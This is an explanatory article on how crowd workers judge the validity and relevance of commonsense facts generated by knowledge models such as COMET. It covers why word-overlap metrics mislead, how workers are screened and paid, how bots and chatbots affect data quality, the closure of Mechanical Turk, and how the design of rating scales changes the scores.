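# Crowdsourced human evaluation of generated commonsense facts

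## What is being judged, and why people are asked

Crowdsourced evaluation of commonsense facts measures how often a language model gets everyday knowledge right. The model generates short statements, such as "wrapping paper is used for wrapping gifts". Researchers pay workers on an online platform to judge whether each statement is true and, in some studies, whether it helps a reader understand a particular story or conversation. The model's score is the share of statements the workers accept. Researchers have published such scores since at least 2018, mostly with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that closed on 30 September 2026.

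People judge generated commonsense facts because no reference book covers them. An encyclopedia gives the height of a mountain, but not what a person does when the wrapping paper runs out. Writers leave such things unsaid because their readers already know them, so what texts mention is a skewed sample of ordinary life, a problem researchers call reporting bias. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) cite it in *ATOMIC* as their reason for asking people for everyday knowledge instead of extracting it from text.

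### Facts, graphs and knowledge models

Researchers usually store a commonsense fact as a triple of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (wrapping paper, used for, wrap gifts). The head and tail can be any phrase, but the relation comes from a fixed list. Because one phrase can occur in many triples, a large collection of triples forms a network, usually called a knowledge graph.

Three graphs recur in this field. ConceptNet, which Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) describe in *ConceptNet 5.5* as words and phrases joined by labelled edges, draws on expert resources, crowdsourcing and games. Most of it concerns what things are and which words go together. ATOMIC, which Sap and colleagues built, holds 877,000 worker-written triples about events and the people in them. For example, if one person compliments another, the other will probably smile or return the compliment. Hwang, Bhagavatula and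 colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, merged much of ATOMIC with a selected part of ConceptNet and added new material on the uses of objects and on what can hinder a plan. The result, ATOMIC-2020, has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations.

Even a graph of that size leaves out most of what people know. A knowledge model is meant to supply the missing facts. *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) took a language model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on triples from a graph. The model learned to predict the tail, word by word, from the head and relation. For example, given "take a nap" and "causes", the target was "have energy". It could then produce tails for heads that were not in its training triples.

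About 59% of the triples that COMET generated for the ConceptNet test were absent from its training data. Some were only shortened versions of training triples, but others were new. For example, the only training triple about mangoes gave their use in salsa, but the model generated the fact that a mango is a fruit. It also generated the claims that dust is found in a fridge and that a finger is found at "your finger", and a human annotator did not mark either as plausible. Knowledge models are meant to generate new triples, but these are hard to evaluate because a fact cannot be checked against a graph that does not contain it.

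### Hank and the wrapping paper

Whether a fact is useful depends on its context, the story or dialogue passage for which a model generates facts. *DIFFUCOMET* (Gao, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2024) introduces a knowledge model that takes in a whole passage and generates a set of facts for it. The paper also provides the story used as an example from here on. Hank has a lot of gifts to wrap for his family. With four still to go, he runs out of wrapping paper, so he finds some shopping bags in the kitchen and cuts them into sheets. The story never explains why he wanted the bags. A reader uses facts about gifts and wrapping to work out that he had not finished wrapping and needed more paper.

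The instructions that went to the workers in this study contain facts of three kinds:

| Fact | Valid? | Relevant to Hank's story? |
|---|---|---|
| (buys gifts for his family, is before, wraps gifts) | yes | yes |
| (paper, capable of, be published at a conference) | yes | no |
| (gift, used for, cooking) | no | no |

A fact is valid if people judge it to be true or likely in general, and relevant if it helps in understanding the given context. The fact about conferences shows why one question is not enough. Papers are published at conferences, and the word "paper" occurs in the story, but the fact is about another sort of paper and explains nothing about Hank. Such mismatches are common. *ComFact* (Gao, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) matched facts from ATOMIC-2020 to stories and dialogues by their shared words, and only about a quarter of the matches were fully relevant.

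A gold reference is a fact that people wrote or approved and that researchers use as the standard for a model's outputs. For ATOMIC, up to three workers answered each question about an event, and each gave up to four answers. For ComFact, workers only approved or rejected candidate facts that a program had drawn from ATOMIC-2020. The approved facts serve as gold references for DiffuCOMET, with about ten or eleven per story.

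Neither method yields a complete list of the right answers. Three people who give four answers each can supply at most twelve of the many things a person might do before making coffee. In ComFact, a fact that is missing from ATOMIC-2020 cannot become a gold reference, however well it fits Hank's situation. Some references are also wrong. When Sap and colleagues asked new workers to check theirs, the workers judged 86.2% of them valid.

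### Why word overlap cannot settle the matter

When gold references are available, a program can compare the generated texts with them instead of having workers judge the texts. The best-known such program is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed for machine translation, where human evaluation could take months. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many of the words and short word sequences in an output also occur in the human references. The variant BLEU-1 looks only at single words. CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed for image captions, measures how close a sentence comes to the consensus of many human descriptions of the same picture.

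BLEU-1 measures word overlap, so it can score a false fact above a true one. In the example of Hank's wrapping paper, suppose the gold tail for "wrapping paper, used for" is "wrap gifts". A model that generates "cover presents" has the same fact in other words but gets a BLEU-1 of 0, while a model that generates "eat gifts" gets 0.5. The DiffuCOMET instructions include (paper, not capable of, wrap gifts) as a false statement, which differs from the true one only by the word "not".

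The same thing happens with real outputs. Sap and colleagues compared people's answers with their model's answers about what somebody needs to do before baking bread. The people's answers were to buy the ingredients, prepare the dough and turn on the oven. One of the model's answers was "go to the store", which is sensible but shares only the word "the" with the human answers. Sap and colleagues called BLEU "a crude measure" for this reason and also asked workers to judge the outputs.

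Results that Hwang and colleagues published in 2020 show most clearly how much difference this makes. They gave several models the same 5,000 head-relation pairs from ATOMIC-2020, and each model generated the tails. Workers then judged the completed facts, and a program computed the overlap scores on the same outputs. GPT2-XL and GPT-3 are general language models. The two COMET models are GPT2-XL and the smaller BART, each trained further on the graph.

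| Model | Facts accepted by workers (%) | BLEU-1 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 36.6 | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| GPT-3 | 73.0 | 0.299 | 0.175 |
| COMET (GPT2-XL) | 72.5 | 0.407 | 0.653 |
| COMET (BART) | 84.5 | 0.469 | 0.658 |

The overlap scores, BLEU-1 and CIDEr, both rank the weakest model last and the strongest first, but they are misleading in the middle of the table. Workers accepted 73.0% of GPT-3's facts and 72.5% of those from COMET (GPT2-XL), a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of 5,000. Yet GPT-3 scored 0.299 on BLEU-1 and COMET (GPT2-XL) scored 0.407, while COMET's CIDEr score of 0.653 was nearly four times GPT-3's 0.175. CIDEr also makes the opposite error, since the two COMET models' CIDEr scores barely differed even though workers found a gap of 12 percentage points between them.

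A likely explanation is that COMET had learned the graph's phrasing along with its content. Its training triples came from the same collection as the references, so it tended to use similar wording. GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt and would have phrased the same knowledge differently. All four models are long out of date, and the figures are now useful as evidence about the scores rather than about what language models know.

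A second comparison in the same study is, if anything, stronger evidence against relying on automatic scores. TransOMCS is a graph of 18 million triples that a program extracted from web text, and workers accepted only 41.7% of a sample from it. When Hwang and colleagues trained BART on this graph, workers accepted 23.8% of the facts it generated, compared with 75.5% when the same model was trained on ConceptNet. The BLEU-1 scores ranked the two versions in the opposite order, with 0.351 for TransOMCS and 0.172 for ConceptNet. BERTScore, which matches words by numerical representations of their meaning rather than by spelling, was 0.678 for the TransOMCS version, the highest value of any model in the study. The test items differ between graphs, so the comparison is not strictly like for like, but the reversal is what one would expect if the scores track resemblance to the references, whether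 or not the references are true.

Other kinds of text generation have the same problem. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) reports that the correlation between BLEU and human ratings of dialogue weakened after the researchers removed punctuation and very common words, which carry little of the meaning. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) describes a test that scored each human reference as if it were a system's output, using the remaining references as the standard. Real system outputs tended to score higher than the human-written sentences under BLEU, CIDEr-D and two similar measures. The warning has since become routine. Michael J. Ryan's entry on BLEU in *AutoMetrics* (2025), for example, lists tasks with many acceptable outputs among those for which BLEU was never designed.

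One good counter-example is *GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020), which collected explanations of events in short stories and found that BLEU followed human ratings closely, with a rank correlation of 0.891 (1 would mean identical order). But the researchers had designed the task to make this likely. Workers filled in templates with slots for subject, verb and object, which left less room for variation in wording. An item entered the test set only if three workers' answers to it already resembled one another, with an average BLEU above 0.75. Mostafazadeh and colleagues explain this openly, and the design makes sense for a cheap, repeatable test. The result supports trusting overlap scores only on questions to which people give nearly the same answer in nearly the same words. With Hank's story, by contrast, dozens of different facts might help a reader, and a model that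 finds good ones outside the gold list gets little or no credit.

Overlap scores have another weakness when a model must generate several facts for one context. Ten rewordings of the same reference can all score well, even though they all state the same fact. A model can also score well by generating few facts. In the DiffuCOMET study, Gao and colleagues found that one baseline had a high BLEU score because it generated only about two facts per story.

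### The procedure in outline

Most studies follow the same steps. The researchers draw a sample of the facts that a model has generated, such as the 5,000 per graph in the ATOMIC-2020 study. They put each triple into near-plain English, because outsiders would not understand labels like "xWant", which Hwang and colleagues changed to "as a result, PersonX wants". Several workers, usually three or five, then rate each fact without seeing one another's answers. They judge validity from the fact alone, choosing from a short list of answers that in the ATOMIC-2020 study ran from "always/often" true to "invalid", but see the story as well when they judge relevance. The researchers combine the ratings of each fact into a single verdict, most often by majority vote, and report the percentage of facts with a favourable verdict as the model's acceptance rate. GPT-3's rate of 73.0% means that about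 3,650 of 5,000 facts were accepted, which took about 15,000 ratings at three workers per fact.

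## Who the workers are and how they are selected

Most researchers recruited raters of commonsense facts from a pool of Mechanical Turk workers they trusted. Hwang and colleagues, for example, drew their raters for the ATOMIC-2020 study from a pool of 173 workers. The choice of pool affects the scores, since strict workers accept fewer of a model's facts than lenient ones.

### From the crowd to a pool

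Researchers usually screened workers first by their record. They could approve or reject each finished task and restrict new tasks to workers with a high approval rate. Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) required a 98% approval rate over 1,000 earlier tasks and admitted only workers in the United States. Their paper, *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory*, introduced PARA-COMET, a knowledge model that uses the whole story when it generates a fact about one sentence. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) required 1,000 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate. Their paper, *Benchmarking Commonsense Knowledge Base Population with an Effective Evaluation Dataset*, introduced a benchmark, now known as CKBP v1, of about 32,000 candidate facts with human labels for plausibility.

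A high approval rate turned out to be weak evidence of good judgement. Fang and colleagues tested 671 workers who met their approval-rate requirement, and 530 failed. One reason may be that researchers hesitate to reject work that is merely careless. In the DiffuCOMET study, Gao and colleagues told workers that they would reject a task only on evidence of malicious behaviour, such as random clicks or very short sessions. This policy protects honest workers, who lose pay and get a worse record when a task is rejected, but it also lets careless workers keep a high approval rate.

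The platform's own checks could exclude honest workers. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes faulty algorithms that suspended accounts and security rules that could ban members of one household for sharing an internet address. Kauffman once worked full-time on the platform and later organised for Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group, which also had to deal with mass rejections of completed work. Some people therefore had poor records, or none, through no fault of their own.

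Because workers' past records gave so little information, many teams set their own test. For ATOMIC-2020, Hwang and colleagues hand-picked six facts from ATOMIC and ConceptNet, including both easy and tricky relations, and paid workers to take the test. Workers passed if all six of their answers were acceptable, or if five were and they gave a reasonable written explanation for the sixth.

For CKBP v1, the researchers labelled 760 facts themselves and gave each worker ten of them. Workers passed if at least eight of their answers matched, and 141 of the 671 (21%) did. Those 141 then rated ten tricky facts for each relation in a training round and received a graded report that explained the right answer to every one.

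Gao and colleagues recruited 58 workers, all in the United States, who had already qualified for similar tasks run by the same team. The researchers sent them the new instructions in advance, ran a small pilot, and gave feedback on their ratings where necessary.

Pay is harder to compare, because some studies report it by the hour and others by the task. ATOMIC-2020 workers earned about $15 an hour on average. Gabriel and colleagues paid $0.25 a task and estimated that this came to $10–15 an hour, which implies 60 to 90 seconds per task. DiffuCOMET workers received $0.10 a task, so they had to finish one every 24 seconds to earn $15 an hour. The sample validity task in their instructions lists eight statements, which would leave three seconds for each at that pace if the real tasks were as long.

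Workers paid per rating earn more by working faster, but a fact like (paper, capable of, be published at a conference) takes a moment's thought to judge. Paying by the hour can be inexpensive. At $15 an hour and an assumed ten seconds per rating, the 15,000 ratings used to compute GPT-3's score in the ATOMIC-2020 study would cost about $625 before the platform's fees.

### What a short test can detect

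A test of six or ten questions keeps out most people who click at random, but it is poor at distinguishing adequate judges from good ones. The table below gives a worker's chance of passing under three rules, assuming that every question has two possible answers and that the worker is equally likely to match the researchers' answer on each.

| How often the worker matches the researchers | All 6 right | At least 5 of 6 right | At least 8 of 10 right |
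|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random clicks) | 2% | 11% | 5% |
| 70% | 12% | 42% | 38% |
| 80% | 26% | 66% | 68% |
| 90% | 53% | 89% | 93% |

If all 671 people who took the CKBP v1 test had clicked at random, about 37 of them would have passed. Workers who agree with the researchers only 70% of the time would pass more than a third of the time, and would then misjudge 30% of the facts in the real task by the researchers' standard. Requiring six correct answers out of six is stricter, but it rejects almost half of the workers who are right 90% of the time. The second chance in the ATOMIC-2020 test is therefore sensible, because it readmits good workers who made one mistake and can explain why.

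A test also measures only how workers perform while they are taking it. They have more reason to take care then, when they know they will be graded, than once the paid tasks begin. Researchers can deal with this by mixing questions with known answers into the paid tasks.

Asking workers about their own skills seems to be a worse filter than testing them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. As in most ratings of facts, participants read a short text and chose from a fixed list. Most came from Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform that many researchers use. Prolific workers who listed English language among their skills did no better than those in the comparison group (68.5% correct against 69.0%). Seven local students, picked for their results in linguistics classes,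 got 80.8% right, though with so few students the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.104).

### Agreement is easier to raise than accuracy

Screening workers almost automatically raises the agreement between them, which researchers often cite as a sign that the ratings are sound. Workers pass by matching the researchers' answers, and people who match the same answers tend to match one another.

Training has a stronger effect. Suppose the researchers have marked (shopping bag, used for, wrap gifts) as farfetched. A worker who has wrapped a gift in a shopping bag would call it sometimes true, and the graded report would list that answer as a mistake. The worker would then reject similar facts, as the other workers do. Agreement would rise even though people can wrap gifts in shopping bags.

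I would not conclude from this that researchers should leave workers untrained.

Some disagreement comes from misreading the relation, and in those cases the researchers are better judges than the workers. For example, one candidate fact in CKBP v1 was that a person who goes to the nurse gets a headache as a result. A hasty worker could accept it because nurses and headaches are associated, although the headache is normally the reason for the visit. A graded report that explains this error teaches workers what the relation means. The same report can also teach them the researchers' opinion of the world, as in the shopping bag example, and the agreement figure does not separate the two effects.

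Removing workers after they have submitted ratings carries a similar risk. Gabriel and colleagues dropped the ratings of workers who agreed little with the others and often gave incorrect labels. Most of the poor work came from workers who spent less than 20 seconds on a task, at most a third of the time that the pay estimate implies. The removal was probably right, because speed is separate evidence of carelessness. Disagreement alone would not be enough, because if two of three workers share a mistake, a filter based on agreement removes the one who is right.

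Training may have affected agreement between workers, but the two studies' figures do not establish that it did. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.338 for PARA-COMET's validation data and 0.43 for CKBP v1, where pairs of workers gave the same answer 71.5% of the time. But the PARA-COMET workers answered a different question, about relevance to a story, and CKBP v1 kept only facts on which at least four of five workers agreed. It would help if studies reported agreement both before and after removing workers. Checking whether the workers were right, rather than whether they agreed, requires judges who had no part in the screening.

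Selection also determines whose common sense the ratings represent. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge this in their ethics statement, citing a 2016 Pew Research report that found a heavy demographic skew among Mechanical Turk workers.

### Bots, chatbots and inattentive people

Some worker accounts are run by inattentive people or by programs. The pre-registered study *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. An automated check of each respondent's software environment, backed by six behavioural signs, flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as programs posing as people, and 1% or fewer on every other platform.

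The flagged responses looked more like the work of traditional bots than of language-model agents. This is mildly reassuring, but the count excludes any agent that evaded the check. The check had perfectly separated people from agents in pilot testing, but that result covers only the agents tested.

When raters judge each fact as valid or invalid, bots that click at random pull every score towards 50%. If 14% of the ratings came from such bots, a model whose facts people accept 90% of the time would receive 84.4% favourable ratings, and one at 40% would receive 41.4%. The better model would still rank first, but its lead would shrink from 50 points to 43. Comparisons within one study can therefore still be valid, but comparisons between years may not be if the proportion of bots changed. The study's respondents were survey-takers, and a pool of workers who had passed a test would contain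 fewer random clickers.

Differences among the human respondents affected data quality several times more than bots or AI assistance did. Panels that recruit their own members gave the best data, followed by hybrid networks and then marketplaces that pass on respondents from elsewhere. The direct panels charged more per respondent but cost the least per response of acceptable quality.

Workers can also use a chatbot to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had used crowdsourcing to collect free-text answers. Of these, 44 had seen answers they believed were written by a language model. This is the share of researchers who noticed the problem at least once, not the share of workers who cause it. It may also be too low, since 60% of researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing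 had seen such answers, and some of the others may have missed them. Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Almost all 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those who expected it took precautions. Warnings and attention checks were the most common, and about a third disabled copying and pasting. When they found suspect answers, 57% excluded them and 39% rejected the submissions. Rejection is hard to defend when the evidence is stylistic, because an honest worker who writes fluently may go unpaid.

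The survey concerned written answers, and its findings carry over poorly to ratings. The researchers most often recognised model-written text by its style or by how quickly the worker finished. A rating such as "sometimes/likely" has no style to judge, which leaves only the time, and a worker may answer quickly because the fact was easy. The same caution applies to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), which cites Swiss research from 2023 for its claim that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of 30–40%, specifically for producing text.

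There is little direct evidence on whether workers use AI for click-only ratings. Workers have less to gain from cheating on these ratings, because pasting a fact into a chatbot takes longer than judging it. The study of 10 platforms found signs of AI assistance mainly on open-ended or difficult items. In Hartmann's results, the best language models got more than 90% of the pronouns right, so the Prolific workers would probably have scored well above 69% if most of them had consulted one. But workers could still be using browser agents to complete whole batches of ratings without reading them.

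Such an agent would be harder to catch than a random clicker because it would pass the qualification test. It would also make the ratings look better, because if three workers use the same model, their answers will tend to agree. A majority vote would then count one model's answer three times.

### After Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September 2026, citing only "an assessment". It had stopped accepting new customers on 30 July and announced the closure about five weeks beforehand. The notice appeared above a testimonial from the Allen Institute for AI, where Hwang and colleagues worked, about using the platform to build datasets of common sense knowledge. Researchers could approve work and pay bonuses until 30 October, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026), and transaction records remain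 available until 28 January 2027.

The pool of workers had been changing long before that. A Turkopticon organiser quoted by The Next Web described years of decline, in which Amazon invested less and many workers moved to competitors. A team repeating the ATOMIC-2020 evaluation in early 2026 would already have recruited from a different pool than in 2020.

Nobody can now repeat this selection process on the original platform. Other platforms have no exact counterpart to the approval records that served as a first filter, and a pool like the 58 DiffuCOMET workers is hard to reassemble once the accounts are gone. Researchers can still reanalyse old ratings if somebody saved them, ideally with each worker's answers kept separate.

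Amazon named no replacement for Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), but many researchers already had an alternative. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 53 of the 100 respondents with free-text experience had used Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical Turk. Scale AI and Mercor also recruit people for AI work but focus more on specialists. Some teams rely on students or their own members instead. Hartmann paid £15 an hour on Prolific, a very high rate there, and still had to filter out inattentive workers afterwards.

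Changing platforms makes old scores hard to use as a baseline. Suppose Prolific workers accept 88% of a new model's facts. COMET (BART) scored 84.5% on Mechanical Turk in 2020, but the new model's higher score may be due to more lenient workers. To check, researchers can have the new workers also rate a sample of the old model's facts, mixed in with the new ones, without saying which model produced which. If the workers accept only 80% of the old facts, the fair comparison is 88% with 80%. This comparison is rough, since a sample of 500 old facts gives the 80% a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. It also requires the old outputs or a working copy of the model that generated them.

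## Judging whether a fact is valid

New workers can reproduce an earlier score only if they answer the same question the original workers did. Some studies of commonsense facts used a yes-or-no question about validity, while others asked workers how often a fact is true or how likely it is, so the same fact can be judged valid in one study and invalid in another.

### What the worker sees

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write millions of commonsense facts, trained a smaller knowledge model on them, and paid workers to judge samples from both models. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* reproduces the screen the workers saw. Each item shows a fact in three parts, such as "PersonX makes her own clothes", "as a result, PersonX feels" and "artistic". The worker says how often this holds true: always/often, sometimes/likely, farfetched/never, invalid, or too unfamiliar to judge.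 "Invalid" is only for statements that make no sense, while plainly false ones belong under "farfetched/never".

The instructions tell workers to forgive spelling and grammar mistakes. If the tail is "nothing in particular", workers should consider whether doing nothing is a normal response to the event. They should not worry about how many of each answer they give. This matters when a batch comes from a poor model and nearly every fact deserves rejection. Workers can mark outdated or offensive facts with separate tick boxes, so they do not have to call a fact false because they dislike its content.

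### From relation codes to phrases

Workers see a phrase in place of each relation code, and its wording determines what they judge. ATOMIC-2020 has two codes for what a person wants: xIntent for the motive behind an event and xWant for what the person wants afterward. Hwang and colleagues turned them into "because PersonX wanted" and "as a result, PersonX wants". If PersonX gives gifts to Y, "to be thoughtful" fits the first phrase and "to hug Y" fits the second. A worker who saw only the word "wants" could accept either tail under either code.

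Changes in the strength of a claim are easier to miss. Bosselut and colleagues defined xWant as what a person *may* want to do after the event, and xNeed as what the person *might* need to do before it. The ATOMIC-2020 phrases drop these hedges. Suppose a model generates "to take a nap" as an xWant for somebody who wraps gifts. It is hard to deny that the person may want a nap, but many people would reject "as a result, PersonX wants to take a nap." The answer "sometimes/likely" partly restores the hedge. With only yes or no to choose from, the worker would have to guess how strictly to read the sentence.

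Some phrases kept a hedge such as "can". One sample item in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* is that asking someone out on a date "can be hindered by" still dating Sarah, which is true. A figure in the same paper words this relation as "but not if", which would make the fact mean that nobody with a girlfriend asks anyone else out, which is false.

The ATOMIC-2020 scores are consistent with an effect of wording but do not prove one. Workers accepted 96.9% of the graph's facts with "can be hindered by" and 80.8% of those with "as a result, PersonX will". But the two phrases appear with different facts, which could also explain the gap, and workers accepted 91.5% of the facts with "as a result, Y or others will", which has the same verb as the PersonX phrase.

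*NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) used whole questions instead of phrases. For example, the code xNeed became "What did PersonX need?", and the worker judged the answer. This reads more naturally, but a frequency scale suits it less well. One of the most common questions in the data is what will happen next, and an answer about a single situation is likely or unlikely rather than often or seldom true.

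### How many answers to offer

A yes/no question works badly for facts that are neither expected nor absurd. In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016) give the example of a person who flips a coin. Nobody should conclude that it comes up heads, so a rater asked whether this follows will confidently answer no. The rater would also answer no if asked whether it follows that the coin turns into a frog. On a graded scale, the rater can answer just as confidently that heads is plausible.

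Zhang and colleagues derived their scale from linguistic work on words such as "likely" and "possible". They started with very likely, likely, possible and impossible, and split "possible" into plausible and technically possible. For example, if Sam bought a new clock, it is very likely that the clock runs. If two friends are in a heated game of checkers, it is technically possible that a person shoots the checkers. If friends go swimming in the ocean, it is impossible that the ocean is carbonated.

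| Study | Answers offered | What counts as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Bosselut and colleagues, single facts | valid or not | valid |
| Bosselut and colleagues, lists | tick every valid tail | ticked tails |
| Hwang and colleagues | always/often, sometimes/likely, farfetched/never, invalid; opt-out | the first two |
| West and colleagues, GPT-3's facts | the same, with opt-out | the first two |
| West and colleagues, NovaCOMET | the same four, scored 3, 2, 1 and 0 | scores of 3 and 2 |
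| Zhang and colleagues | very likely, likely, plausible, technically possible, impossible | no cut-off |

Researchers still use the five-point scale. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had Prolific workers use it to rate answers from two multiple-choice tests of common sense, with 1 meaning "impossible" and 5 "very likely". Their baseline ratings came from an earlier group who had seen no arguments for or against the answers. In that baseline, the right answers averaged about 4.1 on one test and 4.4 on the other, and the wrong answers 2.3 and 2.4. The typical wrong answer therefore lay between "technically possible" (2) and "plausible" (3). With a yes-or-no question, people would have had to call such an answer valid or invalid, and the researchers could not have told how close the decision was.

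### What a single cut-off hides

Although the ATOMIC-2020 scale has four levels, the published acceptance rates have only two, because "always" and "sometimes" both count as acceptance. Suppose workers rate 100 facts from each of two models:

| | Always/often | Sometimes/likely | Farfetched/never | Acceptance rate | Mean score (3 to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 2.60 |
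| Model B | 10 | 75 | 15 | 85% | 1.95 |

Model B has the higher acceptance rate, but Model A produces eight times as many facts that hold always or often. The mean score ranks Model A higher, but it treats the step from "farfetched" to "sometimes" as equal to the step from "sometimes" to "always", and nobody has shown that raters see them as equal. It is safest to publish the count for every answer.

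The real data are closer to Model B's pattern. Of the facts about social interaction that workers accepted in ATOMIC-2020, they rated most "sometimes/likely". The same was true of ATOMIC and ConceptNet, while facts about physical things leaned slightly towards "always/often". Hwang and colleagues regard this as a strength because they wanted knowledge that holds by default but that further information can overturn. For example, a person may be unable to write stories because they cannot read, but not if they have written stories before. This is a reasonable view of common sense, but it makes the standard behind the graph's 91.3% acceptance rate fairly lenient, since the rate includes every fact that people consider at least sometimes or likely true.

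The threshold for accepting a fact depends on how workers interpret "sometimes". In the instructions for GPT-3's facts, "sometimes/likely" covers anything that is sometimes true, true for some people, or likely, while "farfetched/never" covers anything false, farfetched or unlikely. These definitions overlap. For example, (shopping bag, used for, wrap gifts) is true for some people but unlikely for any given bag, so a careful worker could choose "sometimes/likely", which accepts the fact, or "farfetched/never", which rejects it. Uncertainty between "always" and "sometimes" does not affect the acceptance rate, because both count as acceptance.

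People also seem least consistent near this line. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics rated 120 sentences as clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible or clearly implausible. A language model had written the sentences in sets of four that differed only in who performs the action. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina.

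On a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible), the four kinds of sentence averaged 1.21, 1.89, 2.58 and 3.86. Ratings varied most for the hockey player's kind, which was meant to be somewhat implausible. Its average of 2.58 is just above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect, when near misses received partial credit, so many of the disagreements were between neighbouring answers. Merging the four answers into two removes disputes over whether a goalie is clearly or only somewhat plausible. It keeps the disputes over the hockey player, where a one-step difference now counts as full disagreement.

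West and colleagues trained one version of NovaCOMET with the 3-to-0 score as part of its input, so that it could learn how facts at each level differ. But when they generated new facts, they asked for a score of either 3 or 2, which again merged "always" and "sometimes".

### When workers cannot judge

A worker who has never heard of klebsiella cannot judge whether it is part of bacteria. The ATOMIC-2020 study put such facts in a separate category, "no judgment". This category contained 2.2% of the sample from ATOMIC-2020 and 3.9% of the sample from ConceptNet, but 17.8% of the facts that GPT2-XL generated for heads from TransOMCS, a graph extracted automatically from web text.

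The opt-out is meant for workers who lack the information to judge a fact, but not everyone who chose it lacked that information. Among the facts these workers opted out of judging, Hwang and colleagues found specialised terms like "klebsiella" and references to unknown individuals, as in the claim that "singh" is capable of "bring key". They also found facts that workers apparently wanted to reject but hedged on, such as that a dandelion is used for love.

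Opting out of judging a fact lowers a model's acceptance rate as much as rejecting it does, because the fact still counts toward the total. For the ConceptNet version of COMET (BART), workers accepted 75.5% of the facts, rejected 17.9% and gave no judgment on 6.6%. Excluding the unjudged facts would raise the acceptance rate to 80.8%. The rate for the version trained on ATOMIC-2020 would rise less, from 84.5% to 86.0%, so the gap between the two would shrink from nine points to about five. Excluding unjudged facts is too generous if many of them were invalid, and counting them as failures is too harsh if many were valid. If a study reports all three percentages, as this one did, readers can calculate the rate either way.

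The treatment of opt-outs also matters for critics, the models that learn from human ratings which generated facts to discard. West and colleagues trained their critic on GPT-3's facts with only two classes, "accepted" and "not accepted", so a true fact with an unfamiliar word went into the same class as a false one. The effect was probably small, since only 2.8% of the facts in their evaluation sample received no judgment. But a critic for medical or technical knowledge could learn to discard the facts that ordinary workers do not know.

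### One fact or a list

The early COMET results show how the form of the question can get mixed up with what researchers want to measure. Bosselut and colleagues compared several ways of generating tails. Greedy decoding picks the likeliest next word at every step and produces one tail. Beam search keeps several partial tails at each step and produces a list of finished ones. Five workers judged every tail, and the score was the percentage of their answers that marked a tail as valid. The score was 77.5% for greedy decoding, 63.3% for beam search lists of two and 56.5% for lists of ten.

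The difference between the greedy and beam search results may arise because a model's second choice is worse than its first, but workers also answered a different question for each method. They saw each greedy tail as part of a complete fact and said whether it was valid, whereas for beam search they saw the whole list and selected every valid tail.

Showing workers a list of tails can lower the score even if the facts are equally good. A tail counts as rejected unless the worker selects it, so a worker who skims the list rejects whatever they overlook. A passable tail may also look poor beside a good one.

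The answer "none" complicates the comparison further. Three of the nine relations are about how an event affects other people, and often it does not affect them. Bosselut and colleagues point out that a list can contain "none" only once, so when "none" is right, most of the other tails are wrong. This seems to lower scores a good deal. When lists of two replaced greedy decoding, the average score on these three relations fell from 70.3% to 48.5%, while the average on the other six fell from 81.1% to 70.7%.

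That leaves a drop of about ten points to be explained by weaker second choices, the list form, or both. Weaker second choices alone could account for it if the first tail in each list was as good as the greedy one and the second scored about 60%, which is believable. The results for individual relations fit this explanation less well. For xNeed (what a person needed beforehand), the score fell from 85.6% to 50.7% with lists of two but recovered to 64.2% with lists of ten. For xAttr (how other people see the person), it rose from 77.0% to 84.0% with lists of two. Each relation had only 100 events, so some of this variation is surely noise. Researchers could have separated the two causes by showing workers the same beam-search tails one at a time.

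This problem does not explain COMET's lead over earlier models, because that comparison scored every model on lists of ten (56.5% for COMET against 47.9% for the best earlier model). The 77.5% figure comes from single facts, so it is not comparable with a score from lists.

### A popcorn bucket as a hat

For object uses, the people who wrote the facts and the people who judged them considered different questions. Hwang and colleagues first asked workers which objects an event requires and what each is for. For eating popcorn, a worker might name a popcorn bucket, used for holding popcorn. In a second round, they showed workers only the objects and asked for an unusual, creative or resourceful use that would still be feasible, such as wearing the bucket as a hat to a costume party.

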